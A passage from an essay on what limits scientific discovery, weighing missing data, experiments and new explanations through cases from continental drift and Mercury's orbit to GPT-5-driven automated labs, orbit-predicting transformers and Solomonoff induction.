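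In the 1950s ships towing magnetic instruments found that the seabed was striped with stronger and weaker magnetism. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge proposed in 1963 that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, is magnetised by the Earth's field as it cools, and then moves outwards on both sides. Since the field reverses from time to time, each stripe on one side of a ridge should match one on the other. In 1966 measurements by the research ship *Eltanin* across a ridge in the South Pacific showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern. The widths of the stripes also fitted the dates of magnetic reversals that geologists had worked out from lava on land. Within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

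Wegener's case supports both sides. He found the main idea in libraries half a century before the proof, and he used existing data to argue that continental rock was too light for the land bridges to have sunk into the seabed. Geologists should probably have taken him more seriously, as Alexander du Toit did in South Africa. But they could not have been confident that he was right until someone surveyed the ocean floor. The missing observations therefore explain more of the delay than any failure to use existing data.

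The surveys were also not done to test Wegener's theory. The American navy paid for much of the surveying because it needed information about the seabed for submarine warfare. By the time Vine and Matthews explained the stripes, many of the measurements they needed already existed.

### Failures and know-how

Chemists usually publish the reactions that worked and leave the rest in their notebooks. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia, Alexander Norquist and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania used such notebooks to train a model. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 attempts, many of them failures, made in Norquist's laboratory over a decade to grow crystals containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. They described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and had a program find the combinations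 of properties that distinguished successes from failures.

They then tested the model on organic ingredients that the laboratory had not tried. The conditions it recommended produced crystals in 89 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for conditions chosen by the chemists. The researchers also converted the model into a readable flowchart and drew three new hypotheses from it. One was that when the organic ingredient's electric charge is hard to distort, chemists should pay attention to the sodium in the mixture.

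The failures were essential to this. *Rolling the dice again*, a later account by the same group, explains that a model trained almost entirely on successful reactions cannot learn to predict failure. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* adds that leaving out failures makes a model overconfident.

But Norquist's group had already recorded its failed experiments and ran new ones only to test the model, so the model's success also supports the view that scientists waste the data they have. The obvious remedy is to publish the notebooks. According to Raber's *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions*, the group put its database online and invited other laboratories to add to it.

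Publishing notebooks would not capture tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experimenters have but do not write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but no laboratory succeeded using written instructions alone. All those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, and some of what they learned was so routine to those people that nobody had thought to mention it.

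Automated laboratories could reduce this problem, since a robot can log every movement it makes. But so far they have also created a need for new know-how. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials around the clock, researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop the work until a graduate student logs in to fix it.

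### Systems too complex to predict

In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors concluded that the drugs would prevent deaths and prescribed them. An American trial then gave one of the drugs or a placebo to 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

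Every fact behind the prescriptions was correct, but doctors did not know what happens when someone intervenes. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that nobody can learn this by passively observing a fixed set of data. Mathematicians have shown that observations alone can leave the causes undecided. Duraisamy accepts one substitute for an experiment, a reliable model of the causes. Doctors have no such model for the heart, though engineers have them for bridges.

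Biological measurements also leave out details that better analysis cannot recover. Amodei, who once worked on methods for measuring proteins, notes that even a very large set of such measurements may not show which cells the proteins came from, where in the cell they were, or what stage of growth the cell had reached.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly and at almost no cost. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that this lets AI systems generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. A biomedical test, by contrast, is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer. AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how fast it will advance medicine.

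One reply is that complexity doesn't always prevent prediction, as AlphaFold's success with proteins shows. A more basic objection is that some complex systems stay unpredictable however much anyone measures. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments twice as accurate extend the forecast by only two days. Complexity is a good argument for experiments that directly test what people care about, as drug trials do, but a weaker one for collecting more data in general.

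### Choosing the next test

Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses that has an effect, and each test gives a clear yes or no. The chemist can find it in ten tests by starting in the middle and halving the range after each result. Someone who has to choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure. An archive is like the second case, because it contains the answer only if somebody happened to test the doses just above and below the threshold.

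Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and the saving is usually smaller. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that looked for the best chemical conditions for making a dye. In a simulation using stored measurements, the agent chose which sample to examine next and found the best one in about seven attempts, half the 14.5 that a random order would have taken on average. However, the simulation was possible only because the laboratory had already made the measurements.

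Investigators who can choose their next test can also catch mistakes. Google has built a prototype system that designs molecules, tests them with a robot and revises its designs. In one project, it appeared to have found a molecule that was better at recognising myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. The newspaper article *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that a control experiment then showed that the molecule was not really recognising its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the control, the false result would have been recorded as a success.

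The writer Sarah Constantin thinks this ability to test and revise separates a scientist from a data analyst. Most scientific AI, she writes, fills gaps in data that people collected, generates new examples that resemble the old ones, or searches the literature. These systems can find connections that everyone has missed, but Constantin would not call them AI scientists until they can propose experiments, see the results and try again. She argues that a system can learn causes as well as correlations from experiments, as a baby does when learning to walk. Once AIs can experiment in this way, she thinks, one of the most important differences in principle between them and human scientists disappears.

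*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the same argument to how AI systems are trained. David Silver led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of the study of learning by trial and error. They say that a system that learns only from people becomes an "echo chamber" for what people already believe. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that people got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

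Silver and Sutton also object to training AI on human judgements of its ideas. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system gets no credit for a good idea that the expert underrates. They would score the experiment by its result, such as the measured strength of a new material.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs created by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. It made no observations of the world, so its success shows the value of feedback rather than of new empirical data. Silver and Sutton also claim that existing human data cannot contain new scientific breakthroughs. This claim is too strong, since the idea of treating COVID-19 with baricitinib came from the existing literature.

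### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

The most detailed recent test of these ideas comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they used the language model GPT-5 to search for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. To make proteins this way, technicians break cells open, extract the machinery that builds proteins, and mix it with DNA and many chemicals. The number of possible mixtures is enormous, and small changes can have large effects.

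GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, usually testing each of 78 mixtures four times per plate. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, let them react, usually for about 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each well produced. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch.

Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures, or about 36,000 including other runs. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

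People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When results from identical wells varied too much in the first round, they changed some stock solutions so the chemicals stayed dissolved and the robots could dispense them accurately. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract. The $422 figure comes from test tubes that people filled by hand.

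It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the experiments. GPT-5 designed the first round from what it had learned in training, before it had any results. The big improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data analysis tools and a paper describing the best earlier recipe. That round also used the better DNA and cell extract, so reading, human help and experimental feedback all changed at about the same time.

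Before it was given the paper, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that made the earlier recipe cheap, so part of the answer was available from general knowledge of biochemistry. But GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 additional ingredients, and only some of them were in the best mixtures. The experiments were needed to find out which ones helped and in what amounts.

The result is also narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the savings apply to one protein and one production system. When the researchers used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, it produced only six in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. The work improved a known process with a clear numerical target, which is the kind of problem that best suits an automated laboratory.

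Other laboratories divide the work in a similar way. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system proposes hypotheses about yeast, recommends experiments and revises its hypotheses after seeing the results. People still choose the research priorities and interpret the wider meaning of the findings, according to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

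Faster testing can also produce mistakes faster. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023 its team announced that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, so people still had to establish what the robots had made. The journal later published a correction.

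Companies that build such laboratories make much larger claims. Geoffrey von Maltzahn, the chief executive of Lila Sciences, told Brodsky in *The scientific sprint* that its system had found new catalysts for producing hydrogen in four months, when experts had expected this to take ten years. He also predicted that "something like 100% of science is going to change hands in the next decade". Lila needs investors and partners to believe these claims, and nobody tested the ten-year estimate by carrying out the project it described.

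### Whether intelligence can get round the limits

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, systems that are inherently unpredictable, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Much of this agrees with Kelly, but Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get around many of these limits. A cleverer researcher might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, or design the instrument that collects the missing data.

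Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things. Small groups of talented people make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after they became possible. Amodei therefore expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. His company sells AI and would profit if people believed this, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

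Its main example is weaker than it looks. Amodei says that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But the Japanese researchers who found a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987 did not know what it was for. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with sequences in public databases and found that some of it matched viruses. In 2007 an experiment on yoghurt bacteria showed that the system protects them from infection. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that they could direct one of its proteins to cut DNA where they chose.

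The long delay that Amodei describes therefore included years when nobody had the necessary facts. Smarter researchers could have searched the databases sooner and might have thought of the experiments sooner, but they would still have had to run them.

Amodei accepts that experiments take time and that researchers must repeat some of them in sequence, so he does not forecast a century of progress in one year. He and Kelly therefore disagree mostly about how many rounds of testing a discovery needs and how much of the work researchers can do in parallel. In the example of the 1,024 doses, a laboratory that can run 1,023 tests at once gets the answer in one round instead of ten. Ginkgo's robots similarly traded more tests for fewer rounds when they tested thousands of mixtures in each round. This works when tests are cheap and the results come back within a day. If a round means following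 patients for ten years, running more tests at once will not bring the first result sooner.

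## The view that new explanations are scarcer than data

Some philosophers and scientists think that good guesses are the scarcest thing science needs, and that neither wider reading nor more measurement produces them. A laboratory has no reason to test a thousand doses of a drug until somebody guesses that the drug might work.

### Guessing and testing

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He argued that scientists guess a theory, deduce what it predicts, and then look for a prediction that fails, rather than deriving the theory from observations. No number of white swans can prove the statement "all swans are white", because it covers every swan that will ever live, but one black swan refutes it.

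Popper also argued that nobody can observe without a question in mind. He once told physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they observed, and they asked him what they were supposed to observe.

He thought logic could not explain where the guess comes from, and left that question to psychology. But half a century earlier, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had counted guessing, which he later called abduction, as a third kind of reasoning alongside deduction and induction. His example was a bag of beans.

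Deduction combines a rule, that all the beans in the bag are white, with a case, that this handful came from the bag, to conclude that the handful is white. Induction goes from a white handful from the bag to the conclusion that all the beans in the bag are white, though the next one could still be black. In abduction, someone who knows that the bag holds only white beans finds some white beans on the table and guesses that they came from it. This is the least certain of the three, because the beans could have come from somewhere else, but only abduction explains how they got there.

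The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, adds that a theory can be testable and still not be worth testing. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this, but no scientist would bother, because the theory doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. Scientists could also invent any number of similar theories about other amounts of grass.

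In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A story about a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained winter equally well. If a traveller had reported that it was summer in Australia during the Greek winter, the Greeks could have adjusted the story to fit. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, requires the two hemispheres to have opposite seasons, and nobody can remove that prediction and keep the explanation. When Deutsch says that progress depends on new explanations, he means ones that meet this standard, which most guesses do not.

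### Mercury, Vulcan and general relativity

The point in Mercury's elliptical orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement. In 1859 Le Verrier used records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, some from the 1690s, to show that a shift of 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. At that rate the extra shift would take three million years to carry this point once around the Sun.

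Le Verrier tried the idea that had worked for Uranus and proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, was convinced, and announced a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses for decades. By 1908, photographs from three eclipses had ruled out bodies large enough to account for the shift.

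Astronomers had other explanations for Mercury's orbit, but none was good. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. That gave the right shift for Mercury but was later found to conflict with the Moon's motion. It was also easy to vary, since Hall chose the number to fit and could have chosen another if the shift had been 38 arcseconds. Hugo von Seeliger blamed a cloud of dust near the Sun.

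In 1907 Albert Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel any weight. He guessed that gravity and acceleration are, within a small region, the same thing. Over the next eight years he turned this into general relativity, in which matter and energy curve space and time. On 18 November 1915 he announced that the theory accounted for Mercury's orbit. It adds a small extra turn to each circuit of the Sun:

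6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)]

G is the strength of gravity, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how elongated the ellipse is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Scientists had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

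People who think existing data is underused can point out that the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit had been in print for 56 years when Einstein explained it in 1915, and that mathematicians had studied curved spaces since the 1850s. Einstein needed no new observation to calculate the shift correctly. People who stress new observations can reply that it took years of eclipse photographs to rule out Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain the shift. Many scientists also accepted general relativity only after British astronomers measured the bending of starlight near the Sun in 1919.

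The lack of an idea explains only part of the 56-year delay. General relativity grew out of Einstein's earlier work on light and motion, which relied on James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from the 1860s and on decades of experiments, so nobody could realistically have thought of it in 1859. But from 1905 onwards the main thing missing was an explanation, and more precise measurements of Mercury would not have supplied it.

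### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot make the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue that today's language models could not have invented general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) begins with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory), deduces their consequences, and compares these with experience. Zahavy asks what kind of reasoning could take a scientist from experience to the axioms.

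He first rules out induction. He argues against the view, associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of data compression. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. For example, an orbit and a law of gravity can replace a thick book of planetary positions. Schmidhuber thinks discovery is more enjoyable the faster the description gets shorter.

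Zahavy objects that Einstein had little to gain from compressing the data, because Newton's theory already described almost all of it well. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass, as Newton's theory said. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers could explain by assuming an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a much smaller change than rebuilding the theory of space and time.

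Deduction cannot make the jump either, because it starts from axioms and so cannot supply them. But Zahavy thinks AI could do much of the deductive work. It might detect that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, fits badly with Maxwell's theory. Given Einstein's assumptions, a language model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might also avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them, wrongly believing they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

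That leaves abduction. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist lets go of appear to fall, exactly as they would on Earth. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached his axiom by imagining what this would feel like, and that language models cannot do the same because they have only words. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but says they can't invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. He proposes giving AI systems a simulated physical world in which they can act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences.

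The argument against induction understates how much the data mattered. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that his mistaken equations predicted a shift of 18 arcseconds instead of 43. Zahavy himself lists Mercury among the problems found in those equations by 1915. The anomaly helped Einstein tell a wrong theory from a right one, although it did not suggest the idea of the falling man.

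Compression also has more to offer than Zahavy allows. In Newton's theory every body has two masses, one that determines how hard it is to push and another that determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The two are always equal. A system that only reduces prediction errors would gain nothing from this equality, because the predictions are already correct. One that looks for the shortest description should detect it, because it could store one number instead of two. Zahavy considers a similar reply, and answers that general relativity looked simple only once it was finished, after years of complicated equations that led nowhere. This is a good objection to using compression to find theories, but compression could still be used to choose between them.

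The last step of Zahavy's argument is the weakest. Einstein may have reached his idea by imagining a fall, but that doesn't show it was the only way. He had never been in a lift in empty space, and language models have read many descriptions of falling. Zahavy offers one historical case and no experiment. The obvious experiment is to train a model only on text from before general relativity existed, as DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed.

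### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's explanation.

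They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position of each body. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained only on coordinates. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet would stay where it was.

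The researchers then trained the network further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and star's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had already learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed few examples to learn this task, but its predictions were poor. To find the rule behind those predictions, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the planet's mass but not on its distance from the star. When the researchers ran the program on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

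A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, so nobody could work out the force on a planet from its path alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can both be worked out from their movements, and again found no sensible law.

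Two later studies dispute what this shows. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the further training damaged what the network had learned. They took a similar network, without training it further, and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training of the kind Vafa's team used, the correlation was 0.05. They attribute the drop to the narrow examples in that training, in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the poor results for our own solar system, but it is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa's team trained the network for that test on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

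*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) changed the design of the network instead. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and never properly learned which symbols were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the network was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity matched the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, as if it were calculating orbits Kepler's way. When it was given only the last two, its activity matched the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999.

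The network that resembled Kepler's description made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour that description over Newton's. The network came closer to Newton's description only because people restricted its input, which they did because they already knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends on just the last two. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they found the force inside the network only because they knew to look for it.

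These experiments are good evidence that accurate prediction does not by itself produce an explanation that people can use. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that discovery means finding reusable mechanisms. Newton's force, for instance, explains the tides as well as the orbits of the planets, while Kepler's ellipses describe only the orbits.

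The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a language model could propose a law of gravity, because the networks could not use language. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbots from 2025. They gave the chatbots 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems, without mentioning that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor, but the chatbots had to fill in numbers, not suggest a theory, and much stronger models have come out since.

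### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists often say that they need more data about the brain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record what all 3,510 of its transistors were doing at every moment, which no one can do with the cells of a human brain.

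One of their methods was to disable the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study people with damage to a small part of the brain. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, which one game may happen to need when another doesn't, so it would be wrong to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. Other methods picked up real features, such as the regular signal of the chip's clock, but none revealed how the chip reads instructions and carries them out.

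Jonas and Kording had nearly complete data on the microprocessor they studied and could run any experiment they liked on it. Their methods lacked the concepts, such as the logic gate and the stored instruction, that engineers use to make sense of the same transistors. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that a lack of explanations can hold back discovery even when data are plentiful.

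Brains differ from chips, though, and three games cover a narrow range of behaviour. Someone could have learned much more by writing simple programs for the chip and watching what changed, but they would first have had to guess that the chip follows programs.

### Whether machines can make conjectures

In 1973 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon rejected Popper's claim that there is no logic to finding a theory. He argued that discovery is a search, and that some ways of searching are better than others. Pat Langley then wrote a program called BACON that searched for laws in tables of numbers. It tries dividing one quantity by another if they rise together, and multiplying them if one rises as the other falls.

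Suppose three planets are at distances of 1, 4 and 9 from their star and take 1, 8 and 27 years to orbit it. Distance and time rise together, so the program divides distance by time and gets 1, 1/2 and 1/3. These fall as distance rises, so it multiplies them by distance and gets 1, 2 and 3. The new series rises while the previous one falls, so it multiplies the two together and gets 1, 1 and 1. The program has found that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the time is always the same, which is Kepler's third law.

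Kepler needed years to find his third law, but he also had to think of comparing the planets' distances from the sun with their orbital periods. The users of the program BACON chose those two quantities for it and supplied clean data. BACON shows that a machine can conjecture a formula once people have posed the problem, which is a smaller achievement than deciding that the two quantities are related.

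Language models can search more widely, but they still rely on what they have learned. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested 14 models on data from several sciences. In a task on how much light a substance absorbs, all 14 found the published form of the law, but none found the full law behind the data. In a task on how materials take up carbon dioxide, seven found a formula that did better than the reference one.

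The strongest evidence that machines can produce new ideas comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to the journalist 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the original orbit experiments, called this a real conceptual advance. He said the system had introduced some small new abstractions rather than just trying every possibility. He added that it had also drawn on ideas already in the literature, and he did not compare it to Einstein's leap.

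This weakens any general claim that AI can only rearrange what people have written. It does not refute Zahavy, who was writing about physics, where a new theory has to fit the world as well as the rules of logic. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacterial tails is closer to his subject because it was a correct conjecture about the physical world. But it combined known mechanisms rather than introducing a new kind of thing, as Einstein did with curved space and time.

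Deutsch argues that the laws of physics allow a computer to do anything a brain can do, including inventing explanations. In a 2012 essay he wrote that the obstacle was philosophical, because nobody understood how people create explanations well enough to write a program that does it. The results in mathematics suggest that this understanding may not be necessary, since engineers trained the systems that produced them without a theory of creativity.

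### Whether explanations are the scarcest input

Every discovery in the earlier cases involved a conjecture, including Swanson's about fish oil and Wegener's about continents. People who favour more experiments or better use of records can accept that data cannot turn into a theory until somebody thinks of one. The view conflicts with theirs only if it means that a lack of good conjectures is usually what holds back discovery.

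In several of those cases, new explanations were not scarcer than data. Astronomers had suspected an unseen planet beyond Uranus for years before Le Verrier calculated where to look. Wegener's theory was in print for half a century before surveys of the seabed confirmed it. BenevolentAI identified baricitinib much faster than anyone could test it. The clearest examples of scarce explanations are Mercury's orbit after 1905 and the microprocessor, where people had accurate data but lacked the concepts to explain them.

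AI systems such as Co-Scientist make ordinary conjectures easier to produce, which may move the bottleneck to testing. But explanations that are hard to vary can reduce the amount of testing needed. General relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight passing its edge by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure from Newton's theory, and Einstein could not adjust the number afterwards. Astronomers could therefore test the two theories against each other at a single eclipse.

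## What a fixed body of data can and cannot settle

Kelly thinks an AI could read every paper on ageing and still lack the answer, while others think people have barely begun to use the data they have. Part of this disagreement is about principle, and one way to test both positions is to ask how much a perfect reasoner could learn from existing data. Mathematicians have worked on this question since the 1940s, and some of their answers are exact.

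### Counting bits

In a game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, and the best questions halve the remaining possibilities. Identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses therefore takes log₂ N bits, the number of times N must be halved to reach one. That is three bits for eight hypotheses and only about 27 for 100 million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, builds on this in *Einstein's Arrogance*. A test that only one wrong theory in a million would pass supplies about 20 bits of evidence, so it would leave about a hundred of 100 million candidates. A scientist who picks the right one needs another seven bits, even if the choice feels like a hunch. Einstein said that if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends him, arguing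 that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to single out the right equations from so many others, and that it would be an odd coincidence if he had enough to find them but too little to be confident in them.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. If a hundred theories fit the existing data and a hundred physicists each backed a different one, one of them would sound like Einstein but would be right only by chance.

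Einstein's letters support Hanson. In March 1914 he told Besso that he no longer doubted his theory, whatever an eclipse that summer might show. But that version of the theory still had the mistaken equations and predicted only half the true bending of starlight. The bit count correctly measures how much evidence a theory needs, but we can't reliably judge how much evidence a scientist has from how confident he is.

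### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Counting bits in this way requires a list of hypotheses. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to consider every hypothesis at once. He treated each one as a computer program, written in 0s and 1s, that produces data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. This weighting is an exact form of Ockham's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. As data arrive, his method drops every program that got a digit wrong and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest.

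Suppose the true law involves no chance and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long. That program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and keeps it, because its predictions are always right. Each time the predictor makes a mistake, the programs that were wrong are dropped, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it can halve at most 1,000 times. The predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data go on for ever.

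If the law does involve chance, as radioactive decay does, even a perfect predictor will get some digits wrong. The guarantee is then about how far its probabilities are from the true ones. Apart from a fixed constant, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give it as:

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

M is the probability the predictor gives to a digit, μ is the true probability, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true law. E averages over the data that the law could produce, and Σ adds up the results for both possible digits at every step. For a law of 1,000 bits, the total cannot exceed about 693, no matter how long the data sequence is.

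The guarantee holds only if some program can generate the data with the right probabilities. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics meet this condition. But the method also needs unlimited computation. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Some of these programs run for ever, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so no computer can carry out the method exactly.

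The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. The difference hardly matters when there is a lot of data, but it can decide the ranking of theories when there is little.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A short program can produce a billion 1s and then switch to something else, and the predictor would get the 1s right and make its mistakes after the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter also give the opposite case, in which one complicated image appears repeatedly. Its shortest description takes about a million bits, so the bound on total error is very loose at first, but after one showing the bound on future error is close to zero. Existing data are thus a good guide to new data that resemble them, but the bound guarantees much less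 about other data.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest claim about how much a reasoner could learn from little data. Aliens send humanity an image of about four million bits by making stars flicker once a second, then send another every ten years. The story's humans, who are cleverer than real ones, work out the physics of the aliens' world from a few of these images. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a perfect reasoner with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

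Yudkowsky accepts that a bit of data cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that it carries no information about a quantity it is completely uncorrelated with. But he thinks these limits are far beyond anything people have achieved.

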